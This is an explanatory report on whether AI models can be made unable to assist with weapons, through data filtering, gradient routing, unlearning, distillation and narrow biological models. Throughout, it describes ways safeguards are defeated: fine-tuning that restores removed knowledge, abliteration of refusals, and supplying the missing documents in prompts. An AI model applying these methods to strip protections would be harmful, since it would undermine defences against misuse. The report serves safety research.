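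Tests near the edge of the envelope are the most informative, but they can be dangerous on a real reactor, and computer models may be least reliable there. In three Soviet models of the last seconds of Chernobyl's Unit 4, power rose to roughly 3.5, 9 and 80 times its starting level. None reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button. In one analysis, varying the initial distribution of power by 20% changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached a critical condition from five to 40. When results are this sensitive to small differences, the permitted limit should be well inside the range of conditions tested.

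A useful envelope also lists whatever could reverse the property, such as burnt fuel in a reactor or fine-tuning in an AI model, and who will prevent it. If operators have to keep the plant within its limits by following a manual, the inherent property is only as dependable as they are. Scientists from the institute responsible for the RBMK's physics later concluded that safety "cannot be based on instructions", and that a reactor should shut down automatically when it leaves its limits.

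Designers can also widen the range of safe operating conditions so that fewer limits are needed. The fixed absorbers partly did this, because they held down the void coefficient even when an operator withdrew too many rods, but the 700-megawatt minimum was still an operating rule.

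## How well does leaving dangerous material out of training work?

Developers who filter training data want protection that, like the RBMK's fixed absorbers, doesn't depend on people following instructions. Users can bypass a model's refusals with prompts or remove them with further training, but a model that never learned the dangerous material should contain little for them to extract.

Researchers test this by training pairs of models, one with the material and one without, and then trying to put the missing knowledge back. Most of these models have been far weaker than the ones companies sell.

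### From raw text to a filtered model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the process in detail. They wanted a model that was ignorant of biology useful to a weapon maker, and they worked with fairly harmless material as a stand-in for the most dangerous facts. The process has six steps:

1. Define the subject. The researchers started with 24,453 documents that another team had collected as examples of it.
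2. Flag suspect documents. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the examples, and a program searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of them. About 92% of documents passed without further checks.
3. Review the flagged documents. A term such as "pathogen" also appears in school textbooks, so a classifier (a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents) judged which ones really covered the subject.
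4. Replace what the filter removes. The researchers added documents that the search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw about as much science.
5. Train a model from scratch on the result.
6. Compare it with an unfiltered twin, an identical model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

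Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If 10,000 documents in a collection of a million were hazardous, a filter with these error rates would miss 200 of them and remove about 22,300 documents, roughly 12,500 of them harmless. A stricter filter might catch some of those 200, but it would also remove more harmless science.

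### What the *Deep Ignorance* models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons.

A model can do well on such multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this second version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than an otherwise identical unfiltered model, although a safeguard added after training lowered scores further. The filtered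 models showed no clear loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered twin. Safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also broke some of these safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

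This is a large improvement over earlier safeguards, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the model's training data. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expected good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP documents and questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise. If so, the difficulty of restoring the missing knowledge depends partly on what other people publish, and it could drop suddenly if someone released a suitable collection.

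Researchers also dispute why the filtered models resisted tampering. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance may not come from the missing information, and that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery.

### When the user supplies the information

A user can get around filtering by pasting a document that contains the missing material into the prompt, much as someone could carry a drum of oil into the IAEA's fireproof plant.

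To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. An expert could answer each question from memory, and a non-expert could answer it after reading the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered twin all did well, so the filtered models could read and apply biology they had never learned.

Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models worse at using the abstracts. None of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied them with documents.

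In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness might matter less than it seemed, because anyone who could give a model the right document could also read it themselves. That is plausible for a chatbot that summarises a page, but less so for a model that can find a hundred papers, reconcile them and plan the work.

### Working out Anthropic's "33%"

Also in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues described an experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They reported that filtering information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data cut the model's performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%.

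Accuracy actually fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. The unfiltered model was therefore 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it, and the relative reduction is

(8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 0.33, or 33%.

Suppose a model answers each question either correctly from its training or by guessing at random. A score of 33.7% on 1,000 questions then means it answered about 116 without guessing, and a score of 30.8% means about 77. By this estimate, the filter cut the number of questions the model could answer without guessing by a third, but that number was low to begin with. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%.

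At the chosen setting, the filter didn't significantly harm the model's other abilities, including ordinary chemistry and biology. But the experiment can't show whether filtering would make a highly capable model safe, because even the unfiltered model was barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to test whether fine-tuning could restore the removed capabilities.

They also found that a classifier that accurately identifies harmful documents in tests doesn't necessarily make a good filter for training data. Asking a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether a document was harmful was the most accurate method they compared on artificial test documents. But when they added this check to a cheaper classifier and trained a model on the filtered data, the model answered slightly more of the harmful questions correctly than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect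 that the test documents were too unlike real training data. An assessor should therefore want to see tests of the finished model as well as the classifier's error rates.

### Filtering words instead of documents

If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions *E. coli* once, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the mention or discard the article. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

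One version of token filtering let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. A stricter version replaced those tokens with a placeholder. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology somewhat, but less than document filtering did. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One response described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

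Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times as much training compute a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For their largest model, the slowdown was roughly 7,000 with the stricter token filter and about 30 with document filtering. These figures don't measure how much compute someone would need to restore the knowledge. Restoring it took about 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

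The slowdown grew as the models got bigger. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They suggest that a small model improves on medical text mainly by learning grammar and common words, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned those, so more of its improvement comes from learning medical facts, which are missing from a filtered model's training data.

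Suppose an unfiltered model's error on medical text is 1 ÷ *C*^0.10, where *C* is the computing used to train it, and a filtered model's error is 1 ÷ *C*^0.05:

| Computing used for the filtered model | Its error | Computing an unfiltered model needs for the same error | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The slowdown grows tenfold, but the larger filtered model still makes fewer errors than the smaller one. Roland and colleagues likewise warn that their bigger models remained better in absolute terms at the skills they were supposed to lack. As models grow, filtering can therefore leave them further behind their unfiltered twins even while the filtered models get closer to being dangerous. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help make a weapon needs to know its absolute level of skill.

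Rathi and Radford found that their strictest token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This was unexpected, because a model ignorant of a subject might not recognise it well enough to refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model learned badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Confining a skill to removable parameters

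All these methods depend on labels, and a large collection of text will always contain hazardous passages that nobody has labelled. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that tries to cope with this by keeping the hazardous text in the training data and controlling where the model stores what it learns.

Normally, each piece of training text can change every weight in a model, and the gradient specifies how much to change each one. With gradient routing, the developer reserves a small group of weights for the hazardous subject and lets text labeled as being about that subject change only those weights. After training, the developer sets them to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

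The method can also remove knowledge that a model learned from unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, training on unlabelled text about that subject mostly changes those weights too, an effect that researchers call absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

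Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed knowledge of biology. Gradient routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it made training about 5% or 6% less efficient.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate run for each version. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data.

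When half the training data had no labels, removable modules worked better than filtering. Roland and colleagues measured this with a compute ratio, the share of its training that the unfiltered twin needed to match the model on the subject. A lower ratio means the model lost more of the skill. The ratio was 0.60 with removable modules and 0.85 with filtering. So even the model with removable modules predicted text on the "removed" subjects as well as its twin had 60% of the way through training.

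The results are preliminary. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. Nobody yet knows how the method interacts with the later training that makes a model follow instructions. Researchers have also begun to apply gradient routing to unwanted behaviour that models learn through trial and error, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026).

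If a developer deletes the virology module before publishing a model, users don't get the module, but the developer still has the full version and has to guard it, much as a chemical company has to guard a tank of hazardous chemicals.

### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second measure to filtering. While a model trained on filtered text, they regularly adjusted it to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. This made the medical knowledge about twenty times harder to recover in their largest model. It also made the model somewhat worse at biology, though less so than at medicine.

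Their results look very different from those of the earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Parameters | Method | Fine-tuning tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Filtering out weapons-related biology | About 300 million | Still below the unfiltered twin on test questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Filtering out biology | 85–92 million | Matched the twin on biology text |
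| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Gradient routing for biology | 92 million | Matched the twin on biology text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Filtering out medicine | 0.10 million | Matched the twin on medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Filtering plus suppression | 2.09 million | Matched the twin on medical text |

Two of the filtered models caught up with their twins on text prediction, but the smaller one needed at least 850 times as many tokens as the other, even though it was a quarter of the size. The experiments differed in training data, the amount filtered out and the fine-tuning method, so the table can't show which difference mattered most.

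The results also depend on the test. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppressed models needed about nine times as many tokens as token-filtered models to match the twin on medical text. But by the end of the fine-tuning, the two kinds of model did about equally well on medical questions. Anyone reporting how much fine-tuning recovery took should therefore state what the model recovered. None of these figures measures how much fine-tuning would make a model useful to someone building a weapon.

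### Narrow filters, broad filters and useful science

A filter has to remove enough to work without taking out useful knowledge. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has said that the company looked into filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. Removing only information directly about weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results, and making them work would probably have meant removing a lot of biology and chemistry. Wei wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to medicine and other research.

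Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of data, but this did not give enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs, which it can update when someone finds a way around them. Wei did not rule out filtering for material with little legitimate use outside a small field, such as research papers on how to control AI systems.

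This is the nearest thing to public evidence from a leading developer, but it came without data. Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that several facts were missing:

- how much useful knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability
- whether Anthropic used a simple keyword list or a more careful filter
- whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects
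- whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts
- whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The question about replacement matters because O'Brien's team found that adding more general biology prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge. O'Brien also suggested that a company could avoid the trade-off by giving most users a filtered model, then training a copy on the removed material for biologists who register. This would help a company that keeps its weights private, but not biologists who rely on open-weight models.

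Wei and O'Brien may both be right, because they set different standards. The *Deep Ignorance* models lost the ability to answer certain factual questions, and the unfiltered version had scored only just over 50% on the standard test. Wei wanted a frontier model that was unhelpful to a weapon maker, even with tools. A strong model might also work out missing facts from the biology it still knew, which a weak model couldn't do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

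Evidence from other companies is limited. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, with the same weapons filters it had used for GPT-4o. *Open Technical Problems* cites a 2025 study that found a form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers of biological models have also favoured filtering, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

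Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in relatively few documents, to explain a laboratory method, whereas it needs no such specific knowledge to be rude. Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than virology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether someone wants to fix it or exploit it.

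### O'Brien's reassessment

By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become more pessimistic about filtering. It could stop a model from learning a subject, but O'Brien stressed that it was insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers could fine-tune them or supply the information in a prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments had already shown both weaknesses, but O'Brien now gave them more weight and worried that the paper had been too optimistic.

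The main reason was the progress of AI agents. O'Brien called the 2025 argument about people who could search for themselves a failure to look ahead. O'Brien can program but still gets a lot of help from AI agents that automate experiments. By the same reasoning, someone who already has the right biology papers could benefit from a model that can read and apply them.

O'Brien thought that aggressive filtering might work for a time but would not hold up as models improved. A robust solution would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the facts. O'Brien said this needed new science and not just larger versions of known techniques, and that open-weight developers had barely begun to use even filtering. (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one recent model that its developer filtered.)

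Filtering is still useful. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it one of the most durable defences available, but recommends adding other layers of protection. For an open-weight model, those layers must also be in the weights, and O'Brien's team had found no combination that withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

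## Can a capability be removed after training, or avoided by building a narrow model?

Developers have to filter training data before training, so if tests on the finished model reveal a dangerous capability, they must retrain from scratch to use a better filter. Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by changing the weights of the existing model. Building a narrow model might avoid the problem altogether.

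### Suppressing an answer and removing the knowledge

After unlearning, a model may still have a capability and yet answer every question as if it had never learned it. The difference appears only if something, such as further training, brings the capability back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an example of this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an identical one on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights must still have held much of the language. The same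 thing happened with a model that was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

An assessor therefore can't tell from a model's answers whether unlearning removed a capability or only suppressed it. How quickly the capability returns under further training is better evidence.

One common unlearning method penalises the model for correctly predicting text on the unwanted subject. Another trains it to spread its guesses evenly, so that its output on the subject is uninformative. A third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever the subject comes up. All three can make a model do badly on the subject without erasing what it learned.

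### Reflection's tests on harmless skills

In November 2026, researchers at the AI company Reflection reported on whether existing methods could remove a capability from an open-weight model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, set three requirements:

1. A developer must be able to apply the method to a finished model, after an evaluation has flagged a dangerous capability.
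2. The removal must withstand fine-tuning, and also abliteration, an edit to the weights that strips out a model's tendency to refuse.
3. The method must leave neighbouring and unrelated skills intact.

The researchers used facts about geography, invented films and Harry Potter as harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and programming in Perl as a stand-in for a hazardous skill. They graded the Perl by running the programs the model wrote. A method was allowed to lower the model's success rate in two other languages, Python and Bash, by less than 10 percentage points each. No method met all three requirements on the models tested, which had between 67 million and 8 billion parameters.

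Models often retained facts that they no longer gave in response to direct questions. Proud and Fram trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test, including one about the capital of Canada. The researchers then listed candidates such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa and asked whether each was the capital, yes or no. When the list included the right answer, the models favoured it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model.

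This test would not have helped anyone extract the facts. A much weaker model had supplied the candidates, and over all 159 questions its majority answers were right slightly more often than the defended models' choices. But the test shows that the defended models still held the knowledge. RMU had the same weakness. After the deepest edits, models ranked the true completion of a sentence first only about half the time, yet the yes-or-no questions still identified every true answer. All 24 RMU settings tried on geography also did too much damage elsewhere.

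The attempt to remove programming skill failed differently. When the researchers applied RMU to all 36 layers of the model (the successive stages through which it processes text), its Perl ability declined slowly, then dropped from 46% of problems solved to 11% in six training steps. That leaves a developer almost no room to stop between removing too little and removing too much. In three of five later runs, Bash deteriorated beyond the limit before Perl had fallen to its target. The researchers then added Bash to the skills that RMU was supposed to protect, but Bash still passed its limit first in all five further runs.

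Editing a single layer did less damage to the model's other skills. In all five runs, the researchers found a point where the model had lost more than half its Perl performance while the other skills they measured stayed within the limits. But after training on just eight examples, each model regained at least half of what it had lost. For example, a model that solved 94% of the problems before the edit and 40% afterwards would recover to at least 67%.

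Some gentle edits also partly disappeared when the researchers saved the model. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release weights as 16-bit numbers, which are coarser. A 16-bit weight near 0.0123 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so rounding erases a change of less than half a step. In two early runs, the measured effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy. Rounding also undid some of the gentlest attempts to restore Perl, but stronger attempts kept almost all their gains, so rounding is not a defence. An assessor should test the file that people will download, much as ONR wanted tests of the AP1000's valve actuators as built.

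The last approach was to find the parts of a model responsible for a fact and change only those. Proud and Fram tried four ways, and none clearly beat untargeted editing. One lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged neighbouring film facts. Another seemed to resist recovery, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features.

Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their evidence comes from tests of facts and Perl in fairly small models, not from weapons work, and some of the experiments were exploratory or reused the same test problems. They also tried only a limited range of attacks, which matters more for the methods that seemed to withstand them than for those that failed, because a stronger attack could only make the results look worse. A method that failed on Perl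 might still do better on another skill.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Lee and colleagues also produced the strongest positive result for unlearning. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with a standard unlearning method, then trained a new model with random starting weights to copy the altered model's outputs. Developers already use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of large models.

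The new model read ordinary training text and learned to match the teacher's predictions, which were good on English and close to useless on Korean. The teacher's weights still held some Korean, but its outputs showed so little of it that the new model had almost nothing to copy. When the researchers later trained the new model on Korean, it learned far more slowly than its teacher did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

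Training a new model costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They set each weight to

(1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise,

where α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the old weight is gone) and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20, plus a little noise. More damage made the lost skill harder to relearn but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, for 60% to 80% of the computing needed to retrain. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a perfect filter has to classify all of it.

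The results were less impressive on a more realistic task, in which the researchers used the method to try to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The repair stage used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training, and the researchers suspect that more text would have helped.

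These findings don't contradict Reflection's, because Proud and Fram tested methods that edit an existing model and listed distillation among the things to try next. The two teams' tasks also differed in difficulty, since English and Korean are much easier to separate than Perl and Python, which share many concepts. Weapons-related biology is probably closer to the Perl and Python case, because it overlaps with vaccine and disease research.

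Distillation works better than editing because it comes closer to building a new model, but it also takes more compute for that reason. Lee and colleagues used a model trained on perfectly filtered data as the standard to match, so even a distilled model that met it would share the weaknesses of filtering.

### Why narrow biological models still needed a filter

Building a model for a narrow purpose avoids many hazards without any unlearning. A protein language model, for example, learns by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. It can help a biologist predict how a mutation will affect an enzyme, but it can't write a convincing scam email because its training data contains no sentences.

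A narrow model built only to work with proteins and genes can still pose the hazard that most worries biosecurity specialists, because viruses have proteins and genes too. A model that predicts how mutations affect proteins in general might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers also usually publish the weights of these models, which are small enough for many laboratories to run and adapt.

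Some developers have therefore left certain viruses out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but only slightly worse for other proteins.

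Outside researchers Wei, Siegel and Henderson then tested Evo 2's filter in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. They measured how well the model could predict viral genome sequences, the effects of mutations on a virus, and the severity of the disease a virus causes. Less than an hour of further training on one chip brought Evo 2's predictions of excluded viral sequences up to the level it reached on harmless sequences from its original training. The gains extended to viruses that were absent from the new data but related to viruses in it.

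Without retraining the model, the team also found signals in its internal activity that predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter. The full paper, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, concludes that current filtering practices may not be particularly effective.

Even so, Evo 2's predictions were poor. Their correlation with measured mutation effects was only about 0.2 (1 would be perfect), which Wei and colleagues considered far too low for reliable misuse. Matching ESM-2 is also weak evidence of ability, because ESM-2 does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models. Nobody had trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, so the tests can't show how much ability the filtering removed.

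### Filtered protein models and their twins

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study that did use twins, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Researchers from the institute, Oxford and elsewhere trained models of the ESM-2 type in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They trained some on the full dataset and others on data from which they had removed sets of viral proteins. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries.

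The filters mainly affected the models' performance on viral proteins. Models were scored on how well they ranked mutations by how much each would disrupt a protein, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with laboratory results. Between the smallest size and the largest, the average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained without any viral proteins. On other proteins, both kinds of model gained about 0.23. Filtering also made the models worse at guessing hidden amino acids in viral proteins, but barely changed their guesses on other proteins.

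The filter's effect varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's decline in guessing amino acids. For some other families, the filter hardly affected predictions about mutations. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so they had more ability there to lose. A developer who claims credit for a filter like this would need to report results for each hazard, because a good average could come mostly from one family.

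The protection was also cheap to undo. Further training on the excluded proteins brought the models up to the level of their counterparts trained on unfiltered data, though it slightly worsened their performance on other proteins. Restoring the ability to guess amino acids cost roughly $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $14 for one with 650 million and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion, at the study's price of $4 an hour for a chip.

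Between the two largest sizes, the cost of restoring a model grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times bigger would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which a small organisation could easily afford. This could be an underestimate, because the cost rose faster between the smaller sizes, and the researchers suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The figures leave out the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

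A biologist could also restore some of a filtered model's missing ability by accident, through ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

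The institute summed up filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The researchers suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. In filtering's favour, the models learned little about an excluded virus family from the other families. This need not contradict the Evo 2 tests, because those involved related viruses, which have more in common. The study is limited because the researchers trained each model only once, used one type of model, and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

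Controlling data would help only with sequences that are not already public. Recovering a capability also takes skill, but language models can help people remove the safeguards on biological models, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. GovAI expects filtering to slow or deter misuse, but not to block it.

### Narrow models in public services

Many government tasks do not require a model to have dangerous knowledge. Sarah Edwards, a Labour MP, raised this with the AI Security Institute on 13 October 2026, at a hearing for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Edwards did not see why developers needed to train models on everything, and suggested that public services could use models built for very specific tasks, which would be easier to contain.

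Building a narrow model follows the logic of inherently safer design. A model that sorts pothole photographs by size for a council does not need knowledge of virology, and if its developer trains it only on pictures of roads, it will have no such knowledge to guard. The council can also test it on the kind of pictures it will receive. And since the council has no need to publish the weights, outsiders would not get the chance to retrain the model.

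The usual objection to narrow models is that general ones are more useful. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. Generality can help even with a task that sounds narrow. Suppose a council wants a model to answer letters about housing repairs. One tenant may write in Polish, another may mention a child's asthma, and a third may ask whether a repair affects a benefit claim. A model trained only on repair records would handle these letters badly. The council could also use one general model across many departments instead of paying for a separate model for each.

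This reply is persuasive for correspondence, where nobody can list in advance what people will write about, but much less so for measuring potholes or forecasting ambulance demand, where the inputs and outputs are fixed. A narrow model that lacks dangerous knowledge, such as virology, can still be wrong or unfair. For example, a model that measures potholes can miss a dangerous one.

A department also has to check whether a product was built as a narrow model or is a general model with restrictions. A supplier can fine-tune a general model on housing letters and tell it to discuss nothing else. The product looks narrow to the tenant, but its weights still contain most of the general model's knowledge. The restriction is a guardrail that anyone who obtained the weights could remove.

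## Does designed inability rest on anything like a physical law?

A model trained only on photographs of roads obviously can't explain virology. It is harder to be sure what a filtered general model can't do, because it was still trained on a great deal of chemistry and biology besides the part its developer removed. To treat the missing knowledge as an inherent safety feature, the developer needs some reason to expect that it will stay missing in untested situations.

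### What physics gives a passive system

The designer of a gravity-fed cooling tank can rely on a known physical mechanism, because gravity pulls the water down whenever the path is open. The equations also hold outside the test. A column of water 10 metres high exerts about one atmosphere of pressure at its base in a laboratory in Oregon, and it will do the same in a power station that nobody has built. Westinghouse needed years of tests because friction, boiling and droplets carried by steam are hard to predict, but it never had to test whether a bigger reactor would conserve mass and energy.

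The designer also has no opponent. A check valve may corrode and stick, but nothing in the system benefits from that failure or tries to cause it.

The mechanism behind filtering is only partly understood. Models learn facts from text, so removing the text removes the most direct source of the facts. But no theory predicts what a model will be able to do from the text it was trained on, and researchers dispute why some filtered models resist retraining. Developers rely on curves fitted to results from small models rather than on equations, and they also face people who try to restore the missing capabilities.

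### What the weights cannot contain

The best candidate for a law comes from information theory. Call the secret *S*, the training data *D* and the finished weights *W*. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. If a lock has a million equally likely combinations, the uncertainty about the right one is about 20 bits, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would find it. The mutual information between the secret and the data is the amount by which reading the data reduces that uncertainty:

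I(*S*; *D*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *D*)

H(*S*) is the uncertainty before reading the data and H(*S* | *D*) is the average uncertainty afterwards. If the data always reveal the first three of the six digits, 1,000 combinations remain. That leaves about 10 of the original 20 bits of uncertainty, so the data hold about 10 bits of information about the combination.

Training turns the data into weights. As long as nothing else that goes into training depends on the secret,

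I(*S*; *W*) ≤ I(*S*; *D*).

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing data can't add information about a secret. Suppose the secret is a combination with a million equally likely values. If a model's training data hold no information about the combination, neither do its weights, and the best possible guess is right one time in a million. This is true for a model of any size, however long it trains, and for every attack by someone who has only the weights and no information of their own about the combination.

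In one respect the inequality is better than what the reactor designer has. It is a theorem, so it needs no test at a larger scale, and it holds even against opponents, who can't extract from a model something that never went into it. A saboteur can still close the valve under a reactor's water tank.

There is a sound argument that a lack of knowledge can be an inherent property of the weights, not just a refusal to answer. The argument works best for arbitrary or measured facts, such as a password or an unpublished laboratory result. But most of what a developer would want to remove is science, where the inequality has two gaps.

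### The missing fact may follow from what is left

The inequality limits the information in the model's weights to what is in *all* the training data, including documents with no obvious connection to the secret. Suppose a developer deletes every page that states how much a certain bridge weighs, but leaves a full parts list with the weight of each girder. A reader can still add up the list, so the data fully determine the secret (H(*S* | *D*) is zero), and the inequality permits the model's weights to contain it.

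Mutual information also doesn't account for effort, so a fact counts as present even if working it out would take a thousand years of computing. A model may therefore have much less usable knowledge than the inequality allows, but the developer has to find that out by testing, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

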